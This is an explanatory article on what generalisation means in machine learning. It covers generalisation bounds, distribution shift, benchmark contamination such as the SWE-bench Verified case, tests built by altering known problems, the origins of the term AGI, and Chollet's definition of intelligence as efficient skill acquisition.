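# Generalisation in AI and the dispute over AGI as a goal

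## What does it mean for an AI system to generalise?

In machine learning, a system generalises when it uses what it learned from its training data to solve problems that the data did not contain. A spam filter generalises if it catches a fraudulent message written after its training, whereas a program that only checks messages against a list of known frauds does not. Researchers agree that generalisation matters, but they disagree about how new the problems must be, whether solving them must be useful, and who or what must do the adapting. These disagreements carry over into the argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed name for AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

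### Training, testing and the gap between them

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a small example of generalisation. Bhatia tries to teach a language model the 15 puzzle, a grid of fifteen numbered tiles and one gap in which the player slides tiles until they are in order. Each solved puzzle is written as a string of symbols, with sixteen for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end. The model trains by repeatedly guessing the next symbol and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its guesses. The symbols after the starting board are moves, so a model that keeps guessing well on a board that was not in its training data is solving the puzzle. This requires generalisation because the puzzle has about ten trillion solvable boards, and no realistic training set could include more than a tiny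 fraction of them.

The training distribution is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. If someone makes sliding-puzzle boards by making twenty random moves from the solved position, the distribution contains mostly easy boards and none of the hardest ones. To measure learning, developers hold back some cases as test data. A model's training error is the share of training cases it gets wrong. Its test error is the share of new cases from the same distribution that it would get wrong, which developers estimate from the test data. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors.

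A large gap between training error and test error indicates overfitting. At the extreme, a program could store every training board with its solution and move at random on any other board. Its training error would be zero and its test error close to 100%. Real models overfit less crudely, by learning accidental features of their training sample along with patterns that hold more widely.

How large can the gap be? Suppose a learner has to choose one rule from a list of M candidates on the strength of N examples, all of them independent draws from the training distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, gives the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list satisfies

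|test error − training error| ≤ √( (ln 2M + ln 1/δ) / 2N )

The proof starts with a single rule fixed before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality, which also limits how far an opinion poll is likely to stray from the population, shows that the chance of the rule's training error and test error differing by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). With M rules, the chance that the two errors differ by that much for at least one rule is at most M times this limit, or 2M·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

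With a million rules (M = 1,000,000), 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln 2M is 14.51 and ln 1/δ is 3.00. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.000875, whose square root is 0.0296. Test error therefore lies within about 3 percentage points of training error for all million rules at once, so a rule that gets 2% of the training examples wrong will get at most about 5% of new cases wrong. With only one rule, the margin would be 1.4 points. Having a million times as many rules only slightly more than doubles the margin, because it depends on the logarithm of M.

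A learner must multiply by M because it picks its rule for doing well on the sample, and the rule may have done well partly by luck. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) therefore warns that the single-rule formula does not automatically give a guarantee when the same sample is used to both fit and test a model. Another textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), points out that developers choose from a finite list in this way when they train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on held-back data. For twenty versions and 10,000 held-back examples, the margin is 1.8 points.

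Neural networks have continuously adjustable parameters, so theorists replace M with a measure of how many different labellings a family of rules can reproduce. The margins then grow quickly. For a linear classifier with ten inputs and the same 10,000 examples, the margin in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* is 28 percentage points, which is valid but too wide to be of much use.

### When the test cases come from elsewhere

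*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires a generalisation bound to hold for every distribution, but the sample and the later cases must both come from the same distribution. Test cases from a different range, or with different frequencies, are out-of-distribution, and the bound does not apply to them.

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that a classifier trained to tell oranges from avocados may learn to rely on colour alone. On ripe oranges and green avocados, a colour rule makes as few errors as a rule based on shape and skin, and the bound on generalisation error covers both. The colour rule gets every unripe green orange wrong, even though the bound still holds for the ripe fruit.

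How much a rule's error can rise depends on the share of test cases that come from an unfamiliar source. A rule with 5% error on familiar cases could reach about 14.5% if one case in ten were unfamiliar and the rule failed on all of those. If every case were unfamiliar, the error could be anything up to 100%, and the training sample alone cannot narrow the range. Language models raise the same difficulty. *Understanding LLMs Requires More than Statistical Generalization*, a 2024 position paper, argues that two models can match in test loss, a graded measure of prediction error, and still differ markedly in how they extend a rule to unfamiliar cases. An earlier essay, *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021), argued that the generalisation gap does not help estimate what it takes to reach a capability absent from the training data.

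### Ways for a problem to be new

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest attempt to sort out what generalisation can mean. It covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It describes good generalisation, roughly, as the ability to "transfer representations, knowledge, and strategies from past experience to new experiences", and classifies 619 experiments from 449 papers along five axes.

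| Axis | Question | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why run the test? | Practical use; comparison with human cognition; whether the model learned the intended task; fairness |
| Type | What sort of generalisation? | To new combinations; to new grammatical structures; across tasks; across languages; across domains; robustness to misleading patterns |
| Shift | How do the data differ? | In the inputs; in the right answers; in both; in a way the researchers only assume; in several ways |
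| Source | Where does the difference come from? | Natural differences; a deliberate split of natural data; one artificial part; wholly artificial data |
| Locus | Between which stages does it fall? | Training and testing; fine-tuning and its test; pretraining and later training; pretraining and testing; several |

Pretraining is a model's long first stage of learning from general data, and fine-tuning is later training on something narrower.

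The most familiar test of generalisation uses new cases of the same kind as the training data. Developers split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. By this measure, language systems improved fast. Scores on GLUE, a popular set of language tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 within a year. Hupkes and colleagues contrast this progress with a series of studies in which high-scoring models had learned something other than the task. In one common task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Researchers found that models could learn to answer correctly from the second sentence alone, because words such as "not" appeared so often in the contradictions. A random split does not expose this shortcut, because the same pattern of wording appears in both parts of the dataset.

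Testing a system on data that differs from its training data can expose a failure to generalise. In a covariate shift, the frequency of each input, p(x), changes, but the right answer for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens when a translation system trained on edited prose is given noisy text from the internet. In a label shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. No learner can get both right without a cue to the product, so developers usually add one. In a full shift, both p(x) and p(y|x) change.

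How well a system generalises depends largely on what differs from its training. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that robots adjust to new layouts and scenery more easily than to objects that need a new kind of grasp. After spatulas were added to the training tasks, the robots did better with forks and knives, which need a similar grip but which they had never handled in training. With objects less like the training ones, further training produced poor results and sometimes caused the robots to lose skills they already had.

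A problem can also be new only because it combines familiar parts in a new way. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds puzzle worlds out of interchangeable rules and grades how new they are. The mildest grade is a new puzzle in a familiar world, which is what puzzle benchmarks normally test. Harder grades use a set of rules that never appeared together in training, then a set in which even some pairs of rules never appeared together, and finally a rule that never appeared at all. *CrossEnv* (2026) tests combinations with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. After training, agents of all three sizes did better on combinations of familiar software environments that no training task had combined. The training tasks needed at most 14 tool calls. On tasks needing 16–18 and 24–28 calls, the two larger models kept improving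 as training continued, while the smallest got worse on longer tasks towards the end.

An AI system's performance is hardest to predict on new tasks. Training on one task can improve performance on another, which is called transfer, but it can also make performance worse. *RecurSciBench* (2026) found both effects among agents that carry experience from one scientific data problem to the next. One agent had learned to prefer the simplest of several nearly equal solutions, which led it to discard variables that the answer to a new problem depended on. Another agent did worse overall after each of the six kinds of earlier experience.

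### People and machines

Ilievski and colleagues draw on AI and cognitive science to distinguish three meanings of "generalisation". It can mean a process, such as forming a concept from examples, or the product of that process, which may be a concept, a rule or a trained model. It can also mean applying that product to new data, which they call generalisation as an operator. The mathematical theory deals mainly with application to data from the same distribution, and they note that there is no guarantee for the general out-of-distribution case.

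On their account, people and statistical systems generalise by different processes and arrive at different products. People tend to form sparse abstractions from a few examples, then recombine them and apply them elsewhere by analogy. Statistical systems extract patterns and probabilities from very large datasets. Part of the human advantage lies in priors, which are what a learner knows or assumes about a task before experiencing it. Evolution and a lifetime of experience have already taught people a good deal about objects and other people, so they have more to go on than the few examples they are given. The authors concluded in 2024 that machine generalisations still fail on tasks too far removed from the training data. The robot results of 2026 also worsen as tasks become less like the training data, though both the robot and agent results show real generalisation beyond the training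 cases.

More generalisation is not always better. Some facts, such as the capital of France, should be memorised rather than inferred from a pattern. Ilievski and colleagues class hallucination, in which a language model confidently states a false fact, as overgeneralisation, meaning that the model has extended a pattern past the point where it holds.

### Transfer from training to useful novel challenges

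In current arguments about AI, "generalisation" usually means something closer to *transfer from training to useful novel challenges* than to performance on new samples from the training distribution. Each part of this definition sets a condition that someone could dispute.

To count as generalisation, a system's success must come from what it learned. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes a 2003 program of under 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. Its two programmers had done all the adapting, by writing in methods for kinds of question they had already seen, and they insisted that the program was not intelligent. One check is to compare a system with itself before training, as *CrossEnv* does. With a pretrained model, however, the "before" version already holds most of what the system will ever learn, so the comparison isolates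 only the effect of the last stage of training.

The challenge must be new to the system. A task that is unfamiliar to the user may still closely resemble pretraining material, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) similarly defines novelty-based generalisation as success on tasks the system has never encountered in training or development. In its illustration, every training example has a small ring around it, and only test cases outside all the rings are allowed. The paper concedes that someone still has to define "similar" and decide how close is too close. Outsiders often cannot check whether a task is new, because developers keep the training data private. That is why Hupkes and colleagues needed a category for shifts that researchers merely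 assume, and why contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, is hard to rule out.

Definitions of generalisation based on novelty do not require new tasks to be useful. Adding that requirement excludes trivial novelty, because anyone can generate endless new problems by inventing arbitrary codes and asking for random strings in them, and success on those problems might matter to nobody. But usefulness depends on who is asking. The requirement suits practical aims, whereas a researcher who wants to know whether a model recombines concepts as people do may prefer a useless puzzle because no company has had a reason to train on it. The requirement also constrains claims about generalisation only if someone names the useful tasks beforehand, since calling a task useful or useless after seeing the result can support or defeat any claim.

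Hernández-Orallo offers a definition that is stricter in one respect, because it rules out preparation. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, had defined AI as the making of intelligent machines. Hernández-Orallo proposed dropping the word "intelligent" and defining it as the making of machines that do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". (*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes the phrase as a paraphrase of McCarthy, but it goes further than McCarthy's definition.) The definition requires tasks to be new but not to be useful. On a strict reading, it would exclude nearly everything a large language model does, since developers gather text on as many subjects as they can to prepare it for whatever users may ask. A looser reading excludes only preparation aimed at the task in question, so applying it requires finding out which tasks the developers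 were aiming at.

### One word, several claims

Because the term is ambiguous, both sides of a dispute about generalisation may be right. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, Shashwat Goel (shash42) observes that people who discuss generalisation in language models mean something different each time. One person points to a model that correctly answers a misspelt question in wording nobody has used before. Another points out that developers who know only a description of a test can now create training data to match it, so a high score shows targeted preparation. A third has in mind a system that keeps up as the world and its users' wants change. Goel suspects that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, meant something like this last sense when he said that models still cannot generalise. If so, his remark is compatible with the model's correct answer to the misspelt question.

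Goel would ask how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen, rather than treat "out of distribution" as a yes-or-no matter. Chollet also grades generalisation by degrees. This fits the experiments better than a single boundary, since the robots managed forks but failed on stranger objects. However, it requires a measure of distance between a problem and everything in the training data, and researchers have not agreed on one. Until they do, a claim that a system "generalises" is clearest when it specifies the training data, the test cases and the difference between them.

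### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology that warned of new arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. The phrase caught on separately. According to Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 about AI with broad abilities, feared that their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", which became the book's title. Goertzel learned of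 Gubrud's earlier use some years later. An overview from the engineers' association IEEE, *Artificial general intelligence*, now describes the goal as a machine whose competence transfers across arbitrary tasks, which defines AGI by its ability to generalise. In 2011 Goertzel called the word "general" problematic, conceding that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have since disagreed publicly, partly over how much that limit matters, in an exchange reported by The Decoder.

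## How can testers know that a problem is new to the system?

It is hard to establish that a test problem is new to a large language model, because the model has been trained on much of the public internet. Once a test is public, people copy its questions into forums, papers and code repositories, and later training data may include them. Developers also train models on material made to resemble well-known tests, so even a question that appears nowhere in the training data may be similar to hundreds that do.

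Problems can also be new to different degrees. For example, in a school problem about the price of a 60-minute phone call, changing the caller's name changes the wording but not the answer. Changing the prices makes a new instance, with the same steps but a different answer. Asking for the calculation in base 9 requires a new combination of skills, which the model may have met only separately. A new kind of task would have rules that the model must work out during the test, because nothing it has read describes them. Most precautions against contamination deal with copied wordings and instances, and much less with new combinations of skills or new kinds of task.

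### Searching for copies

A developer can search the training data for passages that also occur in the test. Matching runs of words finds exact copies but misses translations, paraphrases and solutions that describe the same steps differently, so a search that finds nothing does not rule out contamination. The search also does not detect training on similar problems. Outsiders, who cannot search the data, can prompt the model to recite the test. If it does so word for word, the text was almost certainly in the training data. Failure to recite the test is only weak evidence that the text was absent, because a model can benefit from text it cannot reproduce.

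Both copying and faulty marking undermined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. According to Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the tasks, and Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% still contained errors. AI companies routinely quoted their scores on the benchmark when they released a model. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

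OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the tests rejected correct repairs because they required a detail that the task did not mention. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair that used any other name failed. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

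The faulty tasks also helped to reveal contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official repairs. Gemini did so when given only a task's reference number, and Opus reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

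These recitations prove that a model has seen particular tasks, but not how much of its score came from memory. OpenAI did find evidence that models did better on problems they had seen. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and OpenAI now recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases.

### Secret tests and recent problems

Keeping the questions secret prevents copying. The ARC puzzles have hidden test sets, and OpenAI argues for more tests that experts write privately, though these cost more to produce. But outsiders cannot check a hidden test for mistakes like those in SWE-bench Verified. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so they stay secret only if the developer does not keep them. Developers can still prepare specifically for a hidden test using only a description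 or a few public sample questions. Goel, writing as shash42, concludes that fixed benchmarks no longer work, and neither do "live" ones that keep adding questions, unless the kind of question changes unpredictably.

Testers can also use problems written after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data end. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. People scored higher on the 2025 edition, which suggests that it was easier, but the models scored lower, perhaps because they had seen the 2024 problems in training. The comparison is only suggestive, since each edition has just thirty questions and the two may cover different topics.

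If a question was written after a model was trained, the model can't have trained on a copy of it, but it may have trained on similar older ones, and competition problems often reuse established techniques. The question also has to be newer than every stage of training, because developers continue to train models after pretraining. Open mathematical problems are the strongest version of this method, since nobody had a solution for the model to copy.

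### Altering known problems

Testers who cannot find a new problem can change an old one until a memorised answer no longer works. If the score falls, the model may have relied on the familiar version. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four language models on eleven tasks, changing a background assumption but keeping the reasoning procedure the same. OpenAI's GPT-4 added two-digit numbers perfectly in base 10 but got only 23.4% right in base 9, where 8 + 1 is written as 10. Asked to reason step by step, it worked out what 73.5% of a set of Python programs would do, but only 24.8% in an invented version of Python that counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy in judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 87.8% on a normal board to 53.6% when the testers swapped the knights and bishops, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

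A model could fail such a task by overlooking the changed rule, so Wu and colleagues added simple comprehension checks. GPT-4 could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so it understood the rule far better than it applied it. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, so familiarity appeared to matter more than closeness to base 10. GPT-4 could also adapt, as 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its base-9 accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also acknowledged that an altered task may be harder in itself, and that nobody can be sure it was absent from the training data.

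Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes to GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on a large phone bill, and others with an irrelevant remark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models tested.

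| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as support for the view that language models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason formally. The effect of new names and numbers is weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and a score of about 90% on 100 questions has a margin of error of roughly six points. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under the statistical assumptions of a critique by Desi Ivanova and colleagues.

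Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems lowered scores much more than changing the numbers did. In one problem a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total. This is a real mistake, but it does not show that the model had memorised the original question, because the remarks lowered scores even compared with versions that already had new numbers. Some of the remarks are also ambiguous. One problem asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader might wonder whether to leave out the donated ones.

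Altered problems lose their novelty in turn. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, from which any developer can generate practice questions.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

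The tests focused on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before answering. These models beat ordinary language models on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less working, although most were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk tower, yet it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models' training data included few of them.

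In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model would write. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a 64,000-token limit allows at most 12 or 13 disks, and some models wrote that they would stop early to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, several models usually succeeded, though there were few trials.

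Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. They replied that the models typically made their first wrong move on a ten-disk tower within the first 100 moves, long before they ran out of space. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, the model began to fail at around eight disks. It did much better on solvable River Crossing puzzles. It easily solved those with a two-person boat, the size with which the models Shojaee's team had tested failed at three pairs, and it ferried 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. It struggled most with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work.

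Lawsen was therefore right about River Crossing, but limits on length do not fully explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers another explanation. It labelled ten disks in a random order, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and asked for the first part of the solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. By Lawsen's own arithmetic, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.9999 has only about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake.

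The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of novelty. Its solution is in many textbooks, so a taller tower is only a new instance of a familiar problem. The failures of 2025 models on the puzzle showed that they could not reliably carry out a long procedure, which is a different weakness from being unable to handle unfamiliar problems.

### How models of 2026 do

Newer models still fail at long procedures when they work without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to nine adjustable puzzles and tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It again reports that performance collapses sharply once a problem requires a model to track too many steps.

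Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) come closer to testing novelty in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. They point out that a problem that seems new may break down into parts the model has memorised, so they generate hidden rules at random. Each rule consists of many terms, and each term has a switch and checks whether three particular inputs out of twelve are all 1. The rule outputs 1 if an odd number of the switched-on terms are true. The model receives the terms discovered so far and 32 new examples, and has to find the next term from 220 possibilities. To do so, it must first cancel the effect of every known term on every example.

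With 15 known terms, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 solved all ten problems and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved six. With 127 known terms, each solved 3 out of 100. When Koplow and colleagues let the models write and run code, Sol solved 50 out of 50 problems with 127 terms and Opus solved 49. With 255 terms, Sol solved 44 out of 50 and Opus solved 49, but four of Sol's six unsolved problems were due to server failures.

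An additional experiment tested whether two smaller models could carry out a method they already had. After each model had solved a step with a working program, the testers left the program in view but no longer let the model run it. Accuracy on the next step fell to chance. The larger models' results fit the same explanation, that the models can devise a procedure for a rule they have never seen but cannot reliably execute a long one token by token.

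Whether this counts as generalisation depends partly on whether the test is of the model alone or of the model with its tools. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because standard programs for their puzzles were probably in the training data, so a model that wrote one might only be recalling it. This is less of a concern with random rules, although the general method of cancelling known terms may also be familiar. Someone who wants useful work from an AI system would naturally test the model together with its tools.

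### Models with a known reading list

With all these methods, testers have to infer what a model has read. Researchers can know this directly if they train a model themselves on data they have chosen. Zhao and colleagues did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), which examines whether the steps a model writes before its answer reflect general reasoning. They trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters, for example by moving each letter along the alphabet or rotating the order. The models did well on cases like those in training and badly on new combinations of operations, different lengths and altered formats. They sometimes produced sensible-looking steps that led to wrong answers. A little training on the new cases quickly restored accuracy, which Zhao and colleagues interpreted as widening the training distribution, not as better reasoning.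 This design lets researchers be certain that a problem is new to the model, but results from such small, narrowly trained models are weak evidence of what a large model could learn from vast and varied text.

Demis Hassabis has proposed applying the same control to a much harder problem. As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 in *"It's Soon"*, the test is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The date is well chosen because physicists already had important pieces of the theory, but Einstein needed four more years to put them together and find the equations. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. They also knew that Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43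 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain.

Several groups have trained models on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. Training took 90 hours and cost about $1,440. The model imitated the style of the period much better than a modern model did, but was less coherent. For example, its output included a passage on photography in which the exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

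*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a larger model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, and compares it with others whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930, using bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. TypewriterLM scores 1.235 on text from before its cut-off and 1.604 on later text, an increase of 30%. For Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters, the increase is 41%. One would expect these increases if the models had not read later text, but an average would not reveal a few leaked pages about relativity.

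These experiments measure style and prediction, not the ability to do physics, and none of the models quite fits Hassabis's test. Talkie-1930's training data could include accounts of general relativity itself. TypewriterLM's cut-off is close, but a draft of the theory that Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published in 1913 already contained much of its mathematics. GPT-1900, another model in the comparison, has a cut-off before special relativity, so it would have to derive that theory too.

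A pass would be strong evidence of generalisation, provided that the testers had kept later knowledge out of the system. Such knowledge could leak in through misdated books, modern introductions to old texts, or the examples that developers use to teach a model to answer questions. The testers could also help the system because they know the answer. They would give away the central idea if they asked whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time, and they would do part of the system's work if they picked the one good theory out of thousands of attempts. The system would have to select its own best theory, perhaps by checking it against Mercury's orbit. Even a pass without leaks or help would show an exceptional new combination of ideas in only one science, and would not show how well the system learned anything else.

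A model's failure to find general relativity would prove much less than a success. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find it, so the test sets a standard far above ordinary human ability. A model limited to old text also has far less to learn from. GPT-1914 trained on 26.5 billion tokens, whereas large modern models train on trillions, so it might fail because it had too little text and not because it can't generalise. Testers could narrow down the cause by first checking whether the model can solve the standard physics problems of its own time.

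## Can intelligence be defined as efficient learning?

A system that derived general relativity from a 1911 library would be impressive partly because it had so little information to work with. The AI researcher François Chollet built this idea into his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks. Measuring this requires allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much relevant experience it received and how far the tasks went beyond that experience.

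### Buying skill

A high score does not necessarily show that a system generalises, because its developers may have supplied the knowledge or data that produced the score. The 2003 program that took IQ tests relied on knowledge that its two programmers had written into it. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, relied more on data. It learned from about 18 years of human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. A person can become competitive at the game in well under a year. With enough data, a program could play well without learning anything, by looking up the nearest case in a vast store of solved ones.

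ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, calls this "buying" skill and objects that it hides how well the system itself generalises. AlphaStar's results at StarCraft did not show how much practice it would need to learn a different game. Its skill was still real, and people who wanted a strong opponent had no reason to care how it acquired that skill.

### Degrees of generalisation

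Chollet grades systems by how much uncertainty they can handle.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that involve no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that stores the right move for every position |
| Local | New cases of a known task, varying in ways the developers expected | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide group of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
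| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | A human being |

Most of the tests in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* fall low on this scale. The paper counts new combinations of familiar rules as local generalisation, even when some pairs of rules never appeared together in training. It calls success with a completely new rule a small step towards broad generalisation.

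In *Future of AI*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet illustrates the extreme degree of generalisation with a moon landing. A neural network that learned only from examples would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. The comparison overstates how efficiently people learn, because their physics rests on centuries of observation, which Chollet's own definition would count as priors or experience. Chollet also describes language models as helpless with any problem that has no direct equivalent in their training data. Results from 2026 have made that claim outdated. For example, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 succeeded on the randomly generated rules of Koplow and colleagues when it could run code.

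A problem can also be new to a system but familiar to its developers. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would say that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the internet is full of a trick question that compares one kilo of each. According to Deep Learning with Python, developers later patched this failure and others like it, and more than 25,000 people now work full time reviewing models' mistakes and supplying better answers. If a patched model then answers correctly about 12 kilos of steel, that exact question may be new to the model, but its developers had already corrected it on the same trick.

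Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, where the situations must also be new to its developers. He prefers the developer-aware standard because developers pass on what they know through a system's design and training data. That standard is harder to apply to a model with thousands of contributors, since nobody can list everything they knew.

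### Measuring information by the length of a program

Chollet states his definition in terms of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 contain little information, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces the string s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it can also read r. If r is the record of coin flips and s is a copy with one flip changed, H(s | r) is little more than the 20 bits needed to specify which flip changed.

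Chollet's formal model separates a learner from what it learns to do. A task presents situations, scores the responses and gives feedback. The learner, which Chollet calls the intelligent system, writes a "skill program" to respond to the situations and revises it using the feedback. After training, the latest skill program is evaluated on its own. In chess, the skill program picks the moves, and the intelligent system is whatever produced that program. The curriculum is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training. The scope is the set of tasks on which someone wants to compare learners.

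For each task, the tester chooses a threshold, the score that counts as sufficient skill. The solution is the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation. The definition then uses three quantities, each a share of the information in the solution.

Generalisation difficulty is the share that is still missing when one has both the best training solution and the learner's starting state:

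difficulty = H(solution | best training solution, starting state) / H(solution)

The best training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. For the classifier of oranges and avocados, that program may be the colour rule. If the evaluation includes unripe green oranges, the classifier needs a rule about shape or skin. Most of that rule is missing from the colour rule, so the difficulty is high. If the evaluation contains only ripe oranges, the colour rule is enough and the difficulty is close to zero. Including the starting state makes the measure developer-aware, because anything the developers built in no longer counts as missing.

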